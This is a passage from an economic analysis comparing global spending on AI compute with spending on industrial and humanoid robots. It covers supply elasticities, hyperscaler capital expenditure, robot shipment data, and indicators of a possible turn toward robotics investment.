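Todd arrives at a much larger number, about a billion robots a year, by asking what the car industry could make instead. The world builds about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kilograms each, that is 135 billion kilograms of product. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, and Todd assumes that half the industry's capacity by weight would carry over:

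135 billion × 0.5 / 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the conversion might take less than five years. A quick switch has precedent, since car companies moved to making planes and tanks within a few years in the Second World War. Denain and Rivière add that Ford converted a large Kentucky plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

The weak point in Todd's estimate is that it measures factory capacity by weight. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid plant can make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, while car plants make about 0.1 vehicles. On that basis, converting every car plant in the world would yield only about 80 million humanoids a year. Todd's figure requires factories to make roughly ten robots in the space where they now make one car. That might become possible because robots are small, but their joints need slow, careful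 assembly.

Parts are an even bigger obstacle. At six planetary reducers per robot, a billion robots a year would need 6 billion reducers, 2,000 times current annual output. A reader of Todd's essay similarly objects that the supply of parts usually limits output more than the factory itself does, and that robots resemble chipmaking machines more than cars. They think scaling up would take 20 years. That seems too pessimistic if demand is enormous, but the objection is a good reason not to treat converted car plants as finished robot factories.

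Todd acknowledges the uncertainty. Without car plants, doubling output every year from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years. Todd guesses that help from superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past ones. The Epoch AI figures are the better guide for an investor planning for 2030, while Todd's are more useful for judging how large the industry could become once its suppliers catch up.

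### How chip supply compares

AI chips come from a much bigger industry that is already growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Part of that growth comes from better chips. If a dollar buys 27.5 percent more computing power each year, as *GATE* assumes at the start, the value of the stock at current prices has grown about 2.6-fold a year, doubling roughly every nine months.

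To reach Denain and Rivière's central range, humanoid production would have to grow at a similar pace. It would have to double every six to eight months to go from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to between 5 and 10 million a year at the end of 2030. Neither industry is clearly faster overall, so the choice between them depends on which one more money can still speed up.

Chipmakers can raise AI chip output for a while by moving production away from phones and computers. Once they have moved most of what they can, further growth depends on new factories, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to build in the sample that Epoch AI used for *GATE*. After a factory is built, engineers have to reduce defects before it reaches full output.

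Robot factories can be built faster than chip factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière expect a humanoid factory in China to take six to nine months if money is no obstacle. Elsewhere, new plants usually take two years or more, about as long as a chip factory, although converting an American car plant could take six to ten months. The speed advantage is therefore largest in China, and in other countries it depends on having suitable plants to convert.

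### When extra money only raises prices

If suppliers cannot produce more this year, buyers who bring more money simply outbid each other. The *elasticity of supply* measures how far they can respond. It is the percentage increase in output when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is a constant ε, total spending and the quantity that buyers get are related by

quantity ∝ spending^(ε/(1+ε))

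The table shows what happens when buyers double their spending. The last column gives what buyers as a group pay to get additional equipment that would have cost one dollar at the original price, including the higher price on everything else they buy.

| Elasticity of supply | Increase in quantity | Increase in price | Cost of another dollar's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15% | 74% | $5.00 |
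| 1 | 41% | 41% | $2.00 |
| 4 | 74% | 15% | $1.25 |

The values are illustrative, but they show how much a supply limit can change the comparison. A small company can ignore the last column because its order barely affects the market price, but the column matters for a government with a national program and for the handful of companies that buy most of the world's AI chips. *GATE* captures part of this problem with its adjustment costs.

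Chipmakers receive the higher price and can use the money to build factories, so it isn't all waste for the economy as a whole. But they will build only if they expect demand to last until the factories open. *Data center construction boom driving historic manufacturing opportunities* (Kapadia, 2026) raises the same worry about the companies that supply data centers.

Suppose companies spend $100 billion a year on AI chips, and the elasticity is 0.25. Another $10 billion buys only about 2 percent more chips, worth $1.9 billion at the old price. Suppose the same money went into a chip factory that opened two years later. In its first year, the factory would need to produce $1.9 billion of chips, after running costs, to match that purchase. Its chips would also be newer, and it would keep producing them in later years.

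When chip supply cannot expand any faster, the next dollar may do more in physical capacity than in chips. Where it should go depends on what is scarcest. If chips are waiting for electricity, a new chip factory only adds to the number waiting, and the money should go to power plants and transformers. If data centers have power but no chips, it should go to chip factories and the suppliers of their machines. If AI can already run robots well but reducers are scarce, a reducer plant may be a better investment than either a server or a finished robot.

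## What companies are spending on chips and on robots

In 2026, five American technology companies will spend almost 40 times as much on buildings and equipment as the world spends on industrial robots. The gap is smaller in fairer comparisons, but it remains in all of them.

### Spending on compute

The combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, then rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026). In June 2026 they expected $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027.

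The 2026 figure now looks slightly low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four companies other than Oracle spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Adding Wachter and Wachter's $65 billion for Oracle gives about $795 billion, roughly double the 2025 total. The research firm TrendForce, whose count includes four Chinese companies, forecasts $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Even TrendForce's 2026 figure is only about 4 percent of the $25 trillion that *GATE*'s planner would invest in its first year.

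The five companies' spending rose from 0.6 percent of US output in 2022 to 1.2 percent in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter expected it to reach 2.4 percent in 2026. These percentages are somewhat too high because the companies also build data centers abroad. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of US output in the late 1990s.

Some of the money doesn't go to compute. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter. Fitzgerald gives the cloud business's share as over 73 percent, but those amounts work out to 65 percent. Amazon's explanation of its 2026 budget mentions robotics and satellites alongside AI and chips, so the compute total includes some robots. But the total leaves out xAI and smaller cloud companies, which spent about $41 billion in 2025.

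### Spending on robots

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11 percent from about 542,000 the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China installed 354,000 of them and the US almost 38,500. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which would slow growth to about 7 percent a year.

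The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the market value of robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. When the federation published that figure in January 2026, its latest annual data covered 2024, so the average robot installed that year cost about $31,000. At the same price, the 2025 installations would have been worth $18.5 billion.

Humanoid robots add little to the total. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports shipment estimates for the first half of 2026 ranging from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). Another firm, Counterpoint, counted over 22,000 for the half-year and over 38,000 by the end of September, according to *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台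 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (DIGITIMES, 2026). In August, Counterpoint had forecast just over 50,000 for the year, according to *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%* (Yicai, 2026), but the total will be about 55,000 if the fourth quarter matches the third.

AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half and had revenue of almost $300 million, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is at most $31,000 per humanoid, since some of the revenue may come from other products. At that price, 55,000 humanoids would cost $1.7 billion.

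### The ratio and what it leaves out

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the five technology companies | $226 billion | $381 billion | $795 billion |
| Industrial robots | $16.7 billion | $18.5 billion | $20.2 billion |
| Ratio | 14 | 21 | 39 |

The robot values for 2025 and 2026 assume that the average price stays the same.

The top row includes spending on buildings, which the robot row leaves out. Alphabet spent about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking in the third quarter, and the rest on data centers. If the other companies split their spending similarly, and 65 percent of Amazon's spending goes to its cloud business, the five will buy about $470 billion of servers and networking equipment in 2026. That is 21 times the cost of the year's industrial robots and humanoids combined.

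A working robot also needs grippers, conveyors, safety fencing and programming. If these tripled its cost, the ratio would fall to about 7. The robot figures also leave out professional service robots, such as those that move goods around warehouses and hospitals. Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). At $31,000 each, they would have cost another $7.7 billion.

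Machine tools, automated warehouses, robot makers' own factories and investment in robotics startups are also missing. Some of these could be larger than the robot market, as construction and machinery are in Binder's fully automated economy.

The formulas for the best split use stocks of capital rather than annual purchases. At Wachter and Wachter's depreciation rate of 25 percent, the five companies' capital was worth about $900 billion at the end of 2025. The world's 5 million industrial robots would cost about $155 billion to buy new, so the ratio of the two stocks was just under 6. This is lower than the ratio of annual purchases because robots last longer and the surge in compute is recent.

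The imbalance is much larger in the US. American factories installed about $1.2 billion of industrial robots in 2025, less than a three-hundredth of what the five companies spent, though the companies spent some of that money abroad.

### What the spending implies about AI

Wachter and Wachter use the investment surge to estimate how productive companies believe AI has become. Their model has an AI sector and a non-AI sector, and the output of each is

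Y = z^(1−α)·K^α

K is the sector's capital, z is its productivity, and α is set at one third. Companies invest until the marginal return on capital equals the return r that investors require plus depreciation δ:

α·(z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

For AI, the required return (r) is 15 percent a year and depreciation (δ) is 25 percent, so a dollar of capital has to add 40 cents of output a year. Other capital has to add only 12 cents. Since r and δ don't change, the best amount of AI capital (K) rises in proportion to AI's productivity (z), so companies that want twice as much must believe that AI has become twice as productive.

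The estimate starts from 2022, when Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies' $155 billion only replaced worn-out capital. At 25 percent depreciation, the stock was therefore $620 billion. If productivity then jumps by a factor m, companies have to replace a year's depreciation, expand the stock to m times its old size, and maintain the larger stock for three more years:

total investment = 620·[0.25 + (m − 1) + 3·0.25·m]

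Actual and projected spending for 2024–2027 comes to $2,452 billion, which gives an m of about 2.7. Using the newer total for 2026 barely changes the result. A depreciation rate of 15 percent would lower m to 2.2.

They then assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | Annual AI investment afterwards |
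|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | $1.2 trillion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | $3.2 trillion |

If there is no further jump, AI investment falls to a little over half its 2026 level. The ratio of compute to robot spending could therefore drop sharply without anyone buying more robots.

The calculation depends on companies being right, or at least not destroying value on average. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble. It could also be a race in which each company builds for a market share that not all of them can win.

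Wachter and Wachter's model cannot show whether companies should buy more robots. It has no separate stock of robots, and it simply adds AI output to non-AI output, which it holds constant. In the model, therefore, better AI doesn't make robots more valuable, and a shortage of robots doesn't limit what AI can produce. Wachter and Wachter mention Kording and Marinescu's argument that physical work could limit growth, but represent it only through the uncertainty about further jumps.

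Their reasoning can be extended to robots, though they don't do this. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9 percent in 2025. If prices and required returns stayed the same, buyers acted as though robots had become about 9 percent more productive. This suggests buyers don't yet expect AI to transform factory robots, but they could be wrong.

### Why compute gets most of the money

The most obvious explanation is that robots can't yet do enough useful work. Over 60 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, according to Counterpoint figures reported by 杨 (2026) in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehousing 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. Factory demand may be picking up, since the Chinese company UBTech has raised its 2026 shipment target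 for Walker S humanoids from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000.

This explanation works less well for ordinary industrial robots. South Korea has 1,066 of them per 10,000 manufacturing employees, seven times the world average. Its large car and electronics industries are unusually well suited to robots, so other countries couldn't simply match that figure. Still, they could probably make much more use of existing kinds of robots without any advance in AI.

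Companies can copy a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, at almost no cost, but they have to build every robot. This is a good reason to spend heavily on training, although each copy still needs servers to run. The same reasoning applies to the control models that robots share. Chinese companies already use humanoids to collect training data.

Compute probably pays off sooner as well. A cloud company can rent out a server as soon as it is running, while a factory often has to reorganize its work around a robot. In early 2026, Microsoft had $627 billion of contracted future revenue and Google Cloud had a backlog of $460 billion, according to the company filings that Wachter and Wachter collected. But some of the largest cloud customers are AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which are themselves betting on future sales. Meta expects its Muse model to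 need large efficiency gains before it makes money.

Investors could also be buying too much compute, as telecommunications companies did with fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s, or too few robots. For now, computing capacity looks scarce. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Scarcity now is weak evidence about 2028, when much more capacity will be running.

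National policy also influences this spending. China installs about nine times as many industrial robots as the US, partly because it has a larger manufacturing sector. Its latest five-year plan also directs AI research toward physical uses, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

The best reading of this evidence is that humanoid spending is small mainly because the robots can't do enough, and compute spending is large mainly because customers are already waiting. Better data could separate the explanations:

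| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Robots can't do enough tasks | Orders jump soon after robots prove reliable in ordinary workplaces | Robots that already save money quickly still sell slowly |
| Models are cheap to copy | Most compute goes to training | Most compute runs models for customers |
| Compute pays off sooner | Robot sales rise when suppliers offer hourly rental, with no change in the robots | Robots repay their cost as fast as servers but still attract little money |
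| Investors are buying too much compute | Servers sit idle and rental prices fall faster than hardware costs | Servers stay busy and earn back their cost |
| Investors are buying too few robots | Robots in use earn much more than servers after all costs | Robots in use earn less than servers |

### Signs of a turn toward robots

The most useful measure would be the payback time of robots in real workplaces, including the costs of installation, repairs and supervision. Binder calculated a payback time of six weeks for a robot that can do whatever a worker does, but today's robots could take far longer.

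Suppose a humanoid robot costs $31,000 and installing it costs another $31,000. It does half the work of an employee who earns $30,000 a year, and needs $5,000 a year of repairs and supervision. It therefore saves $10,000 a year and takes more than six years to pay for itself, by which time it may have worn out. If better software let the same robot do the work of two such employees, it would save $55,000 a year and pay for itself in under 14 months.

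No one appears to publish regular data on robot payback times. Repeat orders are a rough substitute, because a factory that buys more robots after a trial has probably measured the savings. Shipment totals are less informative because they include robots bought for shows and research.

Orders for machine tools and actuators, the motorized units that move a robot's joints, could give an earlier signal, because robot makers have to order parts and equipment before they can raise production. The most useful figures would cover parts made specifically for robots, since general machine tool orders also rise when car or aircraft production does.

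China's metal and machinery industry installed 78,700 robots in 2025, up 44 percent, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Installations grew by 38 percent in the car industry and 16 percent in electronics. Metal and machinery companies supply other factories, so several more years of such growth would suggest that an industrial buildout was beginning, but a single year could just be a recovery from weak demand.

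Rapid growth in humanoid shipments wouldn't change the balance of spending soon. If shipments tripled every year from 55,000 in 2026, they would reach about 1.5 million in 2029. At today's price, those robots would cost $46 billion, about 3 percent of what TrendForce expects the nine cloud companies to spend in 2027.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) tracks a broader measure, the *network-adjusted capital share*, which is the share of a product's price that goes to capital instead of labor, counting every supplier. Suppose a robot sells for $100, of which $30 goes to the maker's workers, $20 to the owners of its capital and $50 to parts suppliers. If the suppliers buy nothing themselves and split their income equally between labor and capital, capital receives $20 + $25 = $45, or 45 percent of the price.

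For a whole economy, the shares can be calculated from an input-output table:

s = v·(I − A)^(−1)

Here v is the capital income per dollar of each industry's sales, A is the table of purchases between industries used in Binder's calculation, and I is the identity matrix. A share of 100 percent would mean machines could make the product and all its inputs without human labor.

The July 2026 readings show no move in that direction. The share for electronics was flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry was flat and below its peak earlier this century. Stanford classes both as neutral evidence because they fall within the normal range of a simulation based on data up to 2019. Information processing equipment has returned to the share of American business equipment it last held in the early 2000s, which Stanford counts as mild evidence of a transformation. Together, these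 readings fit an economy that is buying more computers but still needs about as much labor to make things.

The capital share could also rise for reasons unrelated to automation. If a chip shortage let manufacturers charge more, their profits would raise capital's share even if they employed as many people as before. A rise would be stronger evidence of automation if hours worked per unit of output also fell along the whole supply chain. Stanford's tracker also relies largely on American statistics, so it could miss the start of a buildout in China, where factories install most of the world's industrial robots.
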